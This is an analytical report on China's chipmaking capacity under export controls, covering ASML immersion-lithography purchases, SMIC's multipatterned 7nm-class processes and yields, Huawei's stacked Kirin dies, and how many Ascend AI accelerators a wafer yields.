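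They also own some from earlier years, so the American Enterprise Institute is probably right that the fleet numbers several hundred. HardverFokusz.hu says that Chinese companies have stockpiled more than 300 lithography systems. That is believable as a count of purchases, since ASML sold China about 250 lithography machines of all kinds in 2024 alone. But the article gives no source for the number and doesn't separate machines in storage from machines in use.

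The newest immersion machines are a small part of the fleet, probably a few dozen in total. If deliveries followed orders, and nearly all of the 90 machines in 2024 were NXT:1980i models, then Chinese fabs received a little over 30 of that model in 2023. The other 25 or so machines delivered in 2023 would be newer models, and the fabs received an unknown number of those in earlier years.

### Stockpiling or building fabs?

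The sales figures include both machines that fabs install straight away to expand and machines that they stockpile. A fab is stockpiling when it buys a machine before it has a use for it, because it fears it won't be able to buy one later.

CSIS thinks that Chinese fabs mostly brought purchases forward. In July 2024 the chief executives of ASML and ASM, a Dutch maker of deposition tools, told investors that Chinese chipmakers would probably soon buy less because they were struggling to "digest" the tools and spare parts they already had. A month later an executive at Lam Research described "inventory stocking" by Chinese customers. CSIS infers that many tools were still uninstalled, though nobody has published a count.

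Toolmakers also say their high sales in China came partly from a backlog of orders. ASML says it had "underserved" China before 2022 and then worked through the backlog, according to heise online's *Lithography systems*. Some toolmakers told the House Select Committee that customers elsewhere cut spending in 2023, which let them ship delayed Chinese orders. The Wire China (2024) also attributed part of China's high share to weak orders from other countries. In October 2025 ASML's finance chief dismissed concerns about stockpiling, according to Parameter's *ASML Stock Surges on Earnings Beat While China Concerns Emerge*. Toolmakers have a reason to play down stockpiling, since talk of it worries investors and encourages politicians to tighten the rules. But the backlog was real, and orders placed in 2021 can't have been a reaction to a rule issued in October 2022.

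China was also building many new fabs, and CSIS believes this expansion would have been enormous whatever the United States did. Foreign chipmakers hesitate to invest in mature nodes because they fear Chinese overcapacity, so China buys most mature-node tools. Memory makers need immersion machines too. YMTC was one of the largest Chinese customers of all five toolmakers, and all five sold to a sister company of the DRAM maker CXMT.

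The mix of purchases can help distinguish stockpiling from expansion. A new production line needs tools for every step, so a company building fabs should buy more of everything, while a stockpiler buys extra of whatever it expects to lose access to. At the exchange rate the House Select Committee uses, ASML's China sales rose from about $3.3 billion in 2022 to $11.6 billion in 2024, while the other four toolmakers' combined sales rose from about $20 billion to $26 billion. Lithography purchases grew much faster than the rest, as we would expect from stockpiling. But ASML started from a low base after underserving the Chinese market, and American rules limited sales by three of the other four companies.

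Later purchases are a second clue to how many machines sit unused. A company with many unused machines should stop ordering for a while, as Chinese fabs seemed to do in early 2026. Purchases then rebounded, which makes a very large stock of unused machines less likely, although companies could be stockpiling again because they fear the MATCH Act, a pending US bill that would restrict ASML's sales to China.

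Chip output should also help show whether new machines are running, but the available figures can mislead. Zhang cites customs data showing that China's chip exports doubled in value in the first eight months of 2026. Most of that increase came from a 96% rise in the average price per chip, and the number of chips exported grew by only about 4%.

The best evidence would be a list of when each machine was delivered and installed. Toolmakers should have most of these dates, because their engineers usually install the machines, and governments could make reporting these dates a condition of export licences.

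CSIS suggests that the surge of imports from buying ahead may have temporarily slowed the growth in demand for Chinese tools. ASML's chief executive made a similar point in October 2026. According to 蕃新聞, he said that Chinese customers have no especially strong motive to develop substitutes while they can still buy from ASML.

### From machines to wafers

The American Enterprise Institute concludes that one year's purchases of immersion machines could support "several million" 7nm-class wafers. It starts with the 129 machines that ASML shipped in 2024 and assigns 70% of them to China, or about 90, which it values at $5–7 billion. Most belong to the NXT:1980i family. Running nonstop at 275 wafers an hour, each could make 2.4 million passes a year (a pass is one exposure of a whole wafer), so 90 machines would make about 217 million. The institute doesn't show how it converts passes into finished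 wafers.

That step depends on how many immersion passes each wafer needs. The institute counts more than 80 lithography steps for a 7nm chip and says that a dozen or so critical layers need two to four exposures each. If the 80 steps already include those extra exposures and all of them use immersion machines, the fleet could print

217 million / 80 ≈ 2.7 million wafers a year.

If the extra exposures are added to the 80 passes, and all twelve layers need four exposures each, a wafer needs 80 + 12 × 3 = 116 passes and the answer falls to 1.9 million. But a fab can print the coarser layers on cheaper dry machines. If only 40 passes need immersion, the first answer doubles to 5.4 million.

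Other figures mostly support the 70% share. The institute takes it from CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from another Washington think tank, and it matches the House Select Committee's count of immersion machines. It also fits ASML's revenue, since $5–7 billion for immersion machines leaves a reasonable amount for the cheaper dry ones the company sold to China that year. However, both think tanks say the 70% went to "Chinese entities", whereas the committee's figure is for sales to China. Foreign companies also run fabs there, so Chinese companies may have received fewer than 90 immersion machines. 2024 was also an exceptional year, and applying the same 70% to 2022 would nearly triple the figure for China's purchases.

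Downtime makes a bigger difference, and fabs also lose time repeating faulty exposures. No public figure exists for Chinese fabs, so the table below assumes each machine achieves 70% of its theoretical output.

The largest correction is for machines that make other products. Most Chinese buyers said they wanted the NXT:1980i for mature chips, and many of them probably do use it for those. ASML's 2024 sales to Chinese companies that were already under US restrictions came to $2.98 billion, about a quarter of its China revenue. That fraction is only a rough guide to the share of machines used for advanced chips, because some of the restricted companies make memory and some unrestricted fabs have links to Huawei. The table uses shares of a quarter and a tenth.

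| Assumptions for the 90 machines bought in 2024 | 7nm-class wafers a year | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| No downtime, all on 7nm, 80 passes per wafer | 2.7 million | 226,000 |
| No downtime, all on 7nm, 116 passes | 1.9 million | 156,000 |
| 70% of theoretical output, all on 7nm, 80 passes | 1.9 million | 158,000 |
| 70% of theoretical output, a quarter on 7nm, 80 passes | 470,000 | 40,000 |
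| 70% of theoretical output, a tenth on 7nm, 80 passes | 190,000 | 16,000 |

These are wafers entering production, before losses to poor yield. The institute's "several million" is best read as an upper limit on what the machines could print if China used them for nothing else.

Actual production is far below that ceiling. The House Select Committee reports only limited growth in China's advanced logic capacity since 2020, and the American Enterprise Institute puts China's current output at 1–2% of the capacity of the US-led chip industry. So something other than the number of immersion machines seems to be limiting 7nm production, perhaps yield or a shortage of the other tools that advanced lines need. This weakens the institute's case for stopping further sales, at least as a quick way to limit AI chips. A fab short of immersion capacity for 7nm could move machines from its mature lines,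 so a ban would probably hurt those lines first.

### How the machines age

ASML's immersion machines may last up to 30 years with regular service, according to CNAS. It estimates that the Chinese fleet would deteriorate significantly within a year if ASML stopped maintaining it. Buying a machine therefore doesn't guarantee that a buyer in China can keep it running.

Some parts wear out with use, including parts of the laser and the seals that hold the water under the lens. An unused machine avoids most of this wear, but it still needs skilled engineers to install and calibrate it, and its software becomes outdated. Chinese fabs have also bought extra parts. Because they own so many machines of one model, the NXT:1980i, they can strip one to repair several others.

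The machines also fall behind as competitors' machines improve. ASML's worldwide revenue from servicing and upgrades rose from €2.0 billion in the third quarter of 2025 (ASML, 2025) to €3.29 billion a year later, partly because of strong demand for upgrades that raise output. Chinese fabs have upgraded older machines too, but some improvements now require Dutch export licences.

Upgrades can greatly improve an old design's resolution. SemiAnalysis' *The Gaps in the New China Lithography* gives the example of Nikon's first deep ultraviolet machine, from 1988, which started with a resolution of 500 nm and eventually reached 250 nm. Overlay is harder to improve because it depends on the stages that carry the wafer, the sensors that find its position and the stability of the lens. Better software can correct repeatable errors but not random ones.

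Under the Dutch thresholds, the older immersion machines have an overlay, or alignment error, of between 1.50 and 2.40 nm. Suppose a fab splits one layer into two exposures and aligns each separately to the layer below. If the errors are independent, the error between the two exposures is about 1.4 times as large, which is up to 3.4 nm on the older machines and up to 2.1 nm on the newer ones. On a line 20 nm wide, these limits are 17% and about 11% of the width. A fab can reduce the problem by sending each wafer back to the same machine for every critical layer, but wafers then have to wait for that machine, which lowers output.

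### How many years the buying secured

Fabs don't use up machines the way they use up chemicals, so after a ban, installed machines keep existing production lines running and stockpiled machines can equip new lines.

ASML's sales give a rough estimate of how much new building the stock could support. If China's normal share of sales is 20%, as ASML expects for 2026, Chinese customers spent about €9 billion more than normal from 2023 to 2025, or roughly a year and a half of normal purchases. With the 2022 share of 14% as the baseline, the excess is about three and a half years of purchases, but 2022 is a poor baseline if ASML was underserving China then. Some of the extra spending also went to old orders or to fabs that are already running. A complete ban on new immersion machines would therefore probably start to limit new fabs for mature chips and memory within one or two years.

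The purchases gave China much more time at 7nm. A quarter of the machines from 2024 alone could print about 40,000 wafers a month, and Chinese fabs could switch others to 7nm if willing to make fewer mature chips. As long as someone can maintain the machines, a shortage of them is unlikely to limit 7nm production before the mid-2030s.

For chips below 7 nm, the few dozen newer machines matter most, and Chinese fabs can't openly buy more of them. ASML told the House Select Committee that making 3–5 nm chips even on these machines would also require advanced deposition and etching tools, and that the yield "would likely be economically unjustifiable".

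## SMIC's 7nm chips without EUV

SMIC prints its 7nm chips on immersion DUV machines. A single immersion exposure is too coarse for the finest layers, so SMIC uses multipatterning. This adds steps to each of these layers, which makes a wafer more expensive and leaves fewer working dies on it.

### Building one layer from several patterns

An immersion machine can print a half-pitch as small as about 40 nm in one exposure, which is a pitch of about 80 nm. SemiWiki's *Stochastic Effects Blur the Resolution Limit of EUV Lithography* puts the limit at 76 nm. The finest wires in a 7nm chip have a pitch of 40 nm or less.

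The simplest solution is to print the layer in two passes. The fab prints every second wire, at a pitch of 80 nm, and etches that pattern into a hard film. It then coats the wafer with fresh resist, prints the missing wires halfway between the first ones and etches again. This method is called litho-etch-litho-etch, and its weakness is that the two exposures can be misaligned. If the wires and gaps should all be 20 nm wide and the second exposure lands 3 nm too far to the right, the gaps alternate between 23 nm and 17 nm, and the wires on either side of a narrow gap are more likely to short-circuit.

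Self-aligned double patterning needs only one exposure to set the positions of all the lines:

1. The fab prints temporary lines, known as mandrels, at a pitch of 80 nm and trims them to a width of 20 nm.
2. A deposition tool covers everything with an even film 20 nm thick, including the sides of the mandrels.
3. An etching tool eats straight down until the film remains only on the sides of the mandrels. These remaining strips are the spacers.
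4. The fab removes the mandrels. Each one leaves two spacers behind, so there are now twice as many lines, at a pitch of 40 nm.
5. The fab etches the pattern of the spacers into the layer below.

Deposition tools can control the thickness of a film much more tightly than a lithography machine can align two exposures, so the lines are very even in width. The gaps are harder to control. If a mandrel is 22 nm wide instead of 20 nm, it leaves a 22 nm gap and the gap next to it shrinks to 18 nm.

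In self-aligned quadruple patterning, the fab uses the first spacers as mandrels for a second set. Every original line becomes four, so a pitch of 80 nm could in principle become 20 nm.

Spacers can only produce long parallel lines, but a circuit needs wires that stop and start, so the fab needs further exposures to cut the lines or block parts of them. Two cuts that are too close together for one exposure have to go on separate masks, unless the chip's designers agree to keep them apart. *SiCarrier's SAQP-Class Patterning Technique* describes a quadruple-patterning method from SiCarrier, a Chinese toolmaker, that could make wires at a pitch of 28 nm with only three masks. The method depends on designers following rules of this kind.

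### Which layers need splitting

The most detailed public measurements come from the teardown lab of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. For *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026), the lab cut through a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor from late 2025, and measured its layers under an electron microscope. SMIC makes this chip on N+3, its third 7nm process after N+1 and N+2. For comparison, the lab measured a MediaTek phone chip made on N6, an improved 7nm process that TSMC, the world's largest foundry, runs with the help of EUV.

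| Layer | Pitch on SMIC N+3 | Pitch on TSMC N6 | What SMIC needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fins (the ridges that form transistors) | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Gates (which switch the transistors) | 57 nm | 57 nm | Double patterning |
| Metal 0 (the lowest wires) | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | Quadruple patterning |
| Metal 1 | 38 nm | 57 nm | Double patterning |
| Metal 2 | 40 nm | about 40 nm | Double patterning |
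| Metal 3 | 44 nm | about 40 nm | Double patterning |
| Metal 4 to 6 | 80–82 nm | not comparable | One exposure |

The lab inferred the method used for the fins and the first three metal layers from the shape and spacing of their lines. The method for the other layers follows from their pitch.

These pitches closely match what the immersion machine can print. Double patterning halves a 76 nm pitch to 38 nm for metal 1 and an 80 nm pitch to 40 nm for metal 2, which is about as fine as it can go. Metals 4 to 6 are at the limit for a single exposure, and the layers above metal 6 have pitches of 128 nm or more, which are easy to print. The fins start from mandrels at an easily printed pitch of 128 nm, which two rounds of spacers divide by four to 32 nm.

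### Why the extra steps are expensive

Cuts leave very little room for error. On N+3's metal 0, the wires are about 22 nm wide and the gaps between them about 10 nm. A cut has to remove the whole width of one wire without touching its neighbours, which leaves about 5 nm of slack on each side if the cut is the ideal size. Older immersion machines can misalign two layers by up to 2.4 nm, which would use up nearly half that slack. The rest has to cover errors in the size of the cut and the roughness of its edges. Fabs can gain some room by making neighbouring lines from different materials, so that an etch removes one and spares the other, but this takes still more steps.

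Multipatterning takes more machine time, but that need not make lithography more expensive. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that Chinese fabs need 1.5 to 2 times as many immersion machine hours per wafer as TSMC needs on EUV machines. It also estimates that an immersion machine costs roughly $55–80 million and an EUV machine $150–400 million, so SMIC may need twice the hours, but on a machine that costs about a third as much. More of the extra cost probably comes from the added masks, deposition and etching, and from the dies that fail. The extra deposition and etching also makes SMIC more dependent on good tools for both, many of which the US and its allies restrict.

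The extra steps also keep each wafer in the fab for longer.

### From a bitcoin miner to the Kirin 9030

SMIC has said little publicly about its advanced processes, and most of what outsiders know comes from teardowns of products that contain its chips. The first of these products was a bitcoin-mining machine from MinerVa, in which TechInsights found a 7nm SMIC chip in 2022. TechInsights' *SMIC’s Next Generation Process* points out that SMIC had been working on 7nm for a long time. A mining chip repeats one small circuit many times, which makes it a good first product for a new process but weaker evidence that SMIC could make a complicated processor.

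Huawei provided that evidence in 2023 with the Mate 60 Pro phone. TechInsights bought one and found that SMIC had made its processor, the Kirin 9000S, with its second-generation 7nm process, N+2 (James, *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card*). The chip includes a 5G modem, which Apple still bought as a separate chip at the time. N+2 is reportedly a close copy of N7, TSMC's original 7nm process (heise online, *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*).

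TSMC made Huawei's Kirin 9000 on a 5nm process until US rules cut Huawei off in 2020. Three years later Huawei again had its own flagship processor, the Kirin 9000S, but it was made on an older generation of process than its predecessor.

SMIC then used N+2 for two more phone processors, the Kirin 9010 and 9020. In May 2025, Chinese reports said that a new Huawei laptop contained a 5nm SMIC chip, the Kirin X90. TechInsights examined the chip and found that it was also made on N+2, according to LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?* SMIC's next advance was N+3, which TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* reported in December 2025 after identifying it in the Mate 80 series' Kirin 9030.

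### Density and efficiency

STEEL Team and colleagues put N+3's density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, 5% above the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. They calculate density from the areas of two common circuits, weighting a simple logic gate at 60% and a storage element at 40%. This is a fairer comparison than counting the transistors on two different chips.

SMIC saved space through cell design as well as patterning. Chip designers build logic from standard cells, small blocks of equal height laid out in rows. N+3's cells are 228 nm tall, compared with 252 nm on N+2 and 240 nm on TSMC's N6. Part of the saving comes from putting each gate's electrical contact directly above the working part of the transistor, which N6 does not do. SMIC also uses only two fins per transistor, which saves space but gives each transistor less current. TSMC offers N6 customers a larger three-fin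 cell for circuits that have to be fast, but the lab found no such option in the Kirin 9030.

The Kirin 9030, Huawei's phone chip, lags much further behind in efficiency than in density. One of Apple's low-power cores does 20% more integer work on 1 watt than the Kirin's fastest core does on 4.5 watts, which is more than five times as much work per watt. The main core of Apple's M1, from 2020, is 57% faster than the Kirin's fastest core at about the same power. The Kirin's graphics are 70–79% faster than its predecessor's in two tests, but the best current phone chips are 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast. Overall, the Kirin performs like the chip in an Android flagship from three years earlier.

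SMIC is responsible for only part of this gap. The lab also blames Huawei's core designs, which are a few generations behind the best. Apple uses newer TSMC processes than N6, so comparing a Huawei phone with an iPhone doesn't show how N+3 compares with N6. The MediaTek chip isn't a good comparison either, because it is a budget processor about a fifth of the size. Isolating the effect of the process would require making the same design at both foundries.

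### What to call N+3

Before anyone had taken an N+3 chip apart, most reports called SMIC's next process 5nm, and the investment bank TD Cowen called it "5.5nm". Huawei and SMIC had reasons not to correct the flattering label. One measurement seems to support it, though it covers only metal 0, the wires that make connections inside a cell. N+3's metal 0 is 32.5 nm, finer than the 36 nm in Intel's latest laptop chips, but Intel's process, called 18A, can use wider wires because it supplies power from the back of the chip.

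Density is a better guide. N+3 is 5% denser than N6 but about 18% less dense than TSMC's N5. STEEL Team and colleagues put N5's density at roughly 138 million transistors per square millimetre. TechInsights calls N+3 a scaled version of SMIC's 7nm technology and "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. It maintained that view in a later study of how SMIC makes each layer, *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis*. Lee (2026), in *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap*, also describes N+3 as 7nm-class.

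N+3 is therefore best described as an advanced 7nm-class process, comparable to TSMC's N6. Analysts' 2024 and 2025 estimates of the cost or yield of SMIC's "5nm" probably refer to N+3 before it went into production.

### How many dies work

SMIC does not publish yields for its advanced processes, so every public figure is an estimate or a leak. In early reports from February 2024, people connected to Chinese chip designers told the Financial Times that SMIC's 7nm yield was less than a third of TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China chipmaker SMIC on track to produce sanctions-busting 5nm processors for Huawei*. Engineers gave Asia Times a more favourable guess that month. In 2025 LaPedus collected estimates from TD Cowen and the consultant Sam Wang, and Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* reported another for AI chips.

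| Date | Who made the estimate | Yield at 7nm | Yield at "5nm" |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Engineers, in Asia Times | 50% | 30–40% |
| June 2025 | TD Cowen, in LaPedus | 60–70%, up from under 40% in late 2023 | under 20%, on a pilot line |
| June 2025 | Sam Wang, in LaPedus | 25–46%, depending on the chip | 15–36%, depending on the chip |
| 2025 | Morgan Stanley, in Wccftech | 30% for AI chips by year-end | no estimate |

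Some of the disagreement disappears once we take the size of the chip into account. If defects fall on a wafer at random, and any defect ruins the die it lands on, then

yield = exp(−area × defect density).

A 6 cm² die, about the size of a large AI chip, has a yield of exp(−0.6), or 55%, at 0.1 defects per cm². At 0.3 defects per cm², the yield falls to exp(−1.8), or 17%, so each working die costs more than three times as much. The same defect densities reduce a phone processor's yield much less because its die is smaller.

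| Die | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 cm² (a phone processor like the Kirin 9030) | 87% | 76% | 66% |
| 4 cm² | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| 6 cm² | 55% | 30% | 17% |

TD Cowen's yield estimate of 60–70% came from a discussion of Huawei's phones, while Morgan Stanley's 30% is for AI chips, which are larger. A larger die is more likely to contain a defect, so both estimates could be roughly right for the same production line if it has between 0.2 and 0.3 defects per cm². A yield figure for SMIC is hard to interpret without the die size.

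The formula underestimates yields for large dies. Wang's 46% yield for a phone chip would imply about 0.55 defects per cm². At that density, only about 4% of 6 cm² dies would work, yet Wang estimates 25% for a large AI chip. In practice, defects tend to cluster, so several often land on the same die and leave others intact. Chip companies can also disable a faulty core and sell the chip with the remaining ones.

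According to the research group Epoch AI, Huawei shrank the logic dies in its AI chips from about 665 mm² to about 400 mm², probably to improve yield as it came to depend more on SMIC. At 0.3 defects per cm², the smaller die would raise the yield from 14% to 30%.

### Where the "40–50% more expensive" figure comes from

The American Enterprise Institute wrote in April 2026 that SMIC's 5nm process costs an estimated 40–50% more than TSMC's equivalent, "with yields as low as 20 percent". These figures are older than the publication date suggests and come from more than one source.

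The 40–50% figure first appeared in a February 2024 Financial Times report, in which three people connected to Chinese chip designers said SMIC charged that much more for 7nm and 5nm than TSMC did for similar processes. The figure compares prices charged to customers, and SMIC's own costs may be quite different.

The figure came up again in March 2025, from Kiwoom Securities, a South Korean broker. According to SemiWiki, a Kiwoom analyst expected SMIC's 5nm yield to be less than a third of TSMC's, which was over 90%, and the price to be 50% higher as a result. A social media post summarising Kiwoom's report changed the price to a cost, and T0@st quoted the post in *SMIC Reportedly On Track to Finalize 5 nm Process in 2025*. TrendForce's *SMIC Reported to Complete 5nm Chips by 2025* (2025) repeated a similar version from another website, giving the figure as the cost of a wafer. Kiwoom's numbers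 are so close to those in the Financial Times that they may not have been a new estimate.

The American Enterprise Institute cites the T0@st article, which gives the yield as roughly one third of TSMC's, which would be about 30%. The 20% figure may come from TD Cowen's estimate for the pilot line, but low yields are normal on a pilot line because it is used to find and fix problems. SMIC has since used N+3 to make chips for phones that Huawei sells in large numbers, so 20% is probably too low for phone chips today, though it could still be about right for a large AI chip.

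The claimed yield and price premium are also hard to reconcile. A yield one third of TSMC's triples the cost of each working die, even if SMIC processes a wafer as cheaply as TSMC. If SMIC charges only 50% more for a working chip, then it or the Chinese government must be absorbing most of the difference. If the premium instead applies to whole wafers, including dies that don't work, a working chip costs the customer 4.2 to 4.5 times as much as one from TSMC. That fits better with engineers' comments to Asia Times that 5nm chips made with immersion DUV could cost several times as much as those made with EUV.

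### How far immersion DUV can go

TSMC's first 7nm process, from 2018, did not use EUV either. TSMC used it to make chips for commercial customers, which shows that multipatterning at 7nm can be profitable. SMIC's low yields in 2023 were probably due more to inexperience and limited access to other tools than to immersion lithography itself.

The comparison is less encouraging for SMIC beyond 7nm. TSMC introduced EUV on an improved 7nm process, for which Huawei was the only customer, and used it again at 5nm. Intel pushed immersion DUV slightly further than TSMC had, to a gate pitch of 54 nm, but that process arrived years late. Companies that could buy EUV machines chose to do so rather than keep adding patterning steps.

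Quadruple patterning can in principle reach a pitch of about 20 nm, finer than the pitch of any wires in a 5nm chip. James wrote in 2023 that multipatterning could take SMIC to 5nm and "potentially 3 nm", though at lower yield and higher cost. STEEL Team and colleagues work out what SMIC's next two processes might look like. The density of each depends on cell height and gate pitch, which together determine a circuit's area.

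| Process | Cell height | Gate pitch | Million transistors per mm² | Similar density to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+3 | 228 nm | 57 nm | 113 | TSMC N6 |
| N+4 (hypothetical) | 198 nm | 54 nm | 138 | TSMC N5 |
| N+5 (hypothetical) | 170 nm | 53 nm | 164 | Intel 18A, in its high-performance version |

For N+4, SMIC would have to shrink metal 2 from 40 nm to about 35 nm, which is too fine for double patterning. Metal 1 would probably need quadruple patterning as well, unless SMIC spaced its wires further apart and accepted less freedom in routing them. The lab considers each change plausible but expects the move to N+4 to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3, which took a little over two years. N+4 may therefore not appear in products before 2028.

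For N+5, SMIC would have to make a different kind of change, thinning the wafer and connecting the power from behind, as Intel does. This would free enough space on the front to space some of the finest wires farther apart, but SMIC would have to master several new processes at once. It could gain little by shrinking the gate pitch further, since about 48 nm has been the practical limit even for fabs with EUV.

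SMIC has fallen behind its own schedule. Mora reports in *China Is Close to Manufacturing 5 nm Chips* that it had hoped to mass-produce 5nm chips by the end of 2024. One of its recent patent applications also suggests a change of priorities. Chen finds in *SMIC's SAQP + LELE Patterning Approach* that the method it describes gives designers more flexibility at looser pitches instead of packing transistors more tightly.

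Most sceptics point to the cost. Burn Lin, a former vice president of TSMC, said in 2024 that SMIC and Huawei could make 5nm chips with the immersion machines they had, but at a very high cost. Douglas Fuller, an expert on China's chip industry, wondered whether the project was a demonstration for the Chinese government. "If money is no object, then it might happen," he told the Financial Times.

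Money seems to matter less to SMIC than to a commercial foundry. Huawei can't go back to TSMC, and STEEL Team and colleagues report that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to a competitor, Hua Hong, because the government told it to. But subsidies can't fully make up for poor yields. If a process needs twice as many steps and half of the dies fail, a fab makes far fewer working chips. China could build more fabs, but it would need more of the restricted tools to fill them. At 5nm, the lack of EUV is therefore more likely to limit how many chips China makes than to stop it making them.

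### Stacking dies instead of shrinking them

Huawei has begun to seek higher density by stacking dies. Its newest phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, went on sale in the Mate 90 series in October 2026 and consists of two dies bonded face to face. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that the upper die, which does most of the computing, is made on N+3 and the lower die, which holds the cache, on N+2. Neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed the processes. Huawei calls the stacking technique LogicFolding. Each major block of the chip spans both dies, so signals can take a short vertical path instead of a long horizontal one.

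Huawei says this raised density by 55% on the same process node, according to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026). Huawei also claims that the main processor cores use 41% less power for the same performance, and the graphics processor 58% less. If independent tests confirm them, these power savings would matter more than the density gain, because efficiency was the Kirin 9030's greatest weakness.

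Huawei says transistor density rose from 155 million to 238 million per square millimetre, according to 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), a Chinese news report. But Huawei appears to count the transistors in both dies and the area of only one. Using the area of both dies, the density would be 119 million, lower than the old chip's 155 million.

Stacking therefore saves space in the phone but doesn't reduce the number of wafers the fab needs. Each die measures about 121 mm², so one processor uses about 241 mm² of silicon, compared with roughly 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. Two small dies have better yields than one large one, but the fab can lose working dies when it bonds them. An online analyst cited by 凤凰网 suggests that these losses may be high, since Huawei puts the chip only in its most expensive Mate 90 models. The research firm Bernstein called the chip an underrated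 breakthrough and estimated that it cuts Apple's lead in phone chips from about four years to three, but said that yield and heat remain unsolved problems for mass production. Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, said before the launch that the company still faced constraints, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026).

Huawei's competitors can stack dies too, and they start with denser ones. Huawei plans to reach 295 million transistors per square millimetre in 2031. STEEL Team and colleagues, using the same counting method, get 460 million for a 2026 AMD accelerator that combines dies from TSMC's 2nm and 3nm processes.

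## From SMIC's wafers to Huawei's AI chips

Huawei's Ascend accelerators are China's main alternative to Nvidia's AI chips. Each contains logic dies, which do the computing, and most also need specialized fast memory packaged beside the dies. Export controls on chipmaking tools affect the supply of both parts, and a shortage of either limits how much AI computing power China can add.

### How many 7nm wafers China makes

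SMIC doesn't publish its 7nm capacity, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives SemiAnalysis's own forecast for everything SMIC makes at 7nm and below: 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The analysts call this forecast conservative.

Nikkei's unnamed sources gave a much lower figure in February 2026. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), they said all of China made fewer than 20,000 such wafers and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years. Some mentioned a further 500,000 by 2030. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* gives the targets as monthly figures and expresses doubt that China can reach them without the best foreign tools.

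A third report, a Financial Times story relayed in The Standard's *News of SMICs bid to double 7 nm chip production*, gives only a growth rate, with SMIC planning to double its 7nm capacity in 2026. Hua Hong, the second Chinese foundry with a 7nm-class process, will add little at first. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

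The first two estimates may differ partly because SemiAnalysis estimates capacity, or what the installed lines could process, while Nikkei's sources described output, and a new line can take many months to reach full output. The earlier calculation from China's immersion machines gave about 40,000 wafers a month, but it relied on a guess about how many of the machines are used for 7nm chips.

### The shortage inside China

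Fifteen Chinese chip designers are competing for SMIC's 7nm-class capacity (Liang and Li, 2026, *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*). Huawei needs that capacity for phones and accelerators. Its consumer chief, Richard Yu, said in September 2026 that China's advanced capacity could not keep up with demand, although Huawei had enough for its current phone shipments. Eric Xu, a rotating chairman, said that Ascend supply fell far short of Chinese demand and urged suppliers to make more, faster. Both remarks appear in 虎嗅网's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026), a Chinese news analysis.

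SMIC's accounts also show a shortage, but mostly of other chips. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that the company used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, when its revenue passed $3 billion for the first time, and that it told customers to expect "fairer pricing". In the third quarter, utilisation rose to 97.3% and revenue to $3.19 billion, 34% more than a year earlier. Average revenue per wafer rose about 11% over the year, partly because SMIC's product mix changed, according to *中芯国际2026年第三季度业绩成色如何* (凤凰网, 2026).

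These figures cover the whole company. SMIC's total capacity is equivalent to about 500,000 300 mm wafers a month, the size used for advanced chips, so even 60,000 wafers at 7nm would be only about an eighth of it. Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, attributed the strong quarter to AI-related demand for power chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*). SMIC's managers expect supply to stay tight through 2027, according to a broker's note by 付 and 王 (2026), *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评*. What Yu and Xu said is better evidence that the 7nm lines are full, because none of this shows it directly.

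### From a wafer to an accelerator

The number of whole dies that fit on a 300 mm wafer is roughly

dies per wafer = π × 150² / A − π × 300 / √(2A),

where A is the area of one die in mm². The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main accelerator of 2025, has two of the older logic dies (about 665 mm² each), and its successor, the 950, has two of the smaller ones (about 400 mm²). The table below uses the yield formula from the discussion of SMIC's process, with 0.2 to 0.3 defects per cm². It also adopts Epoch AI's assumption that 80% of packages survive assembly.

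| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950 |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 |
| Yield | 14–26% | 30–45% |
| Working dies per wafer | 11–21 | 43–64 |
| Finished accelerators per wafer | 4.4–8.5 | 17–26 |

Huawei gets three to four times as many 950s as 910Cs from a wafer because the 950 uses smaller dies. Each 950 has less computing power than a 910C on Epoch AI's measure, but the computing power per wafer still at least doubles.

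Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026, 430,000 of them 910Cs and the rest 950s. At the yields in the table, that takes 8,000 to 13,000 wafers a month. Patel and colleagues also conclude that Huawei needs at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies.

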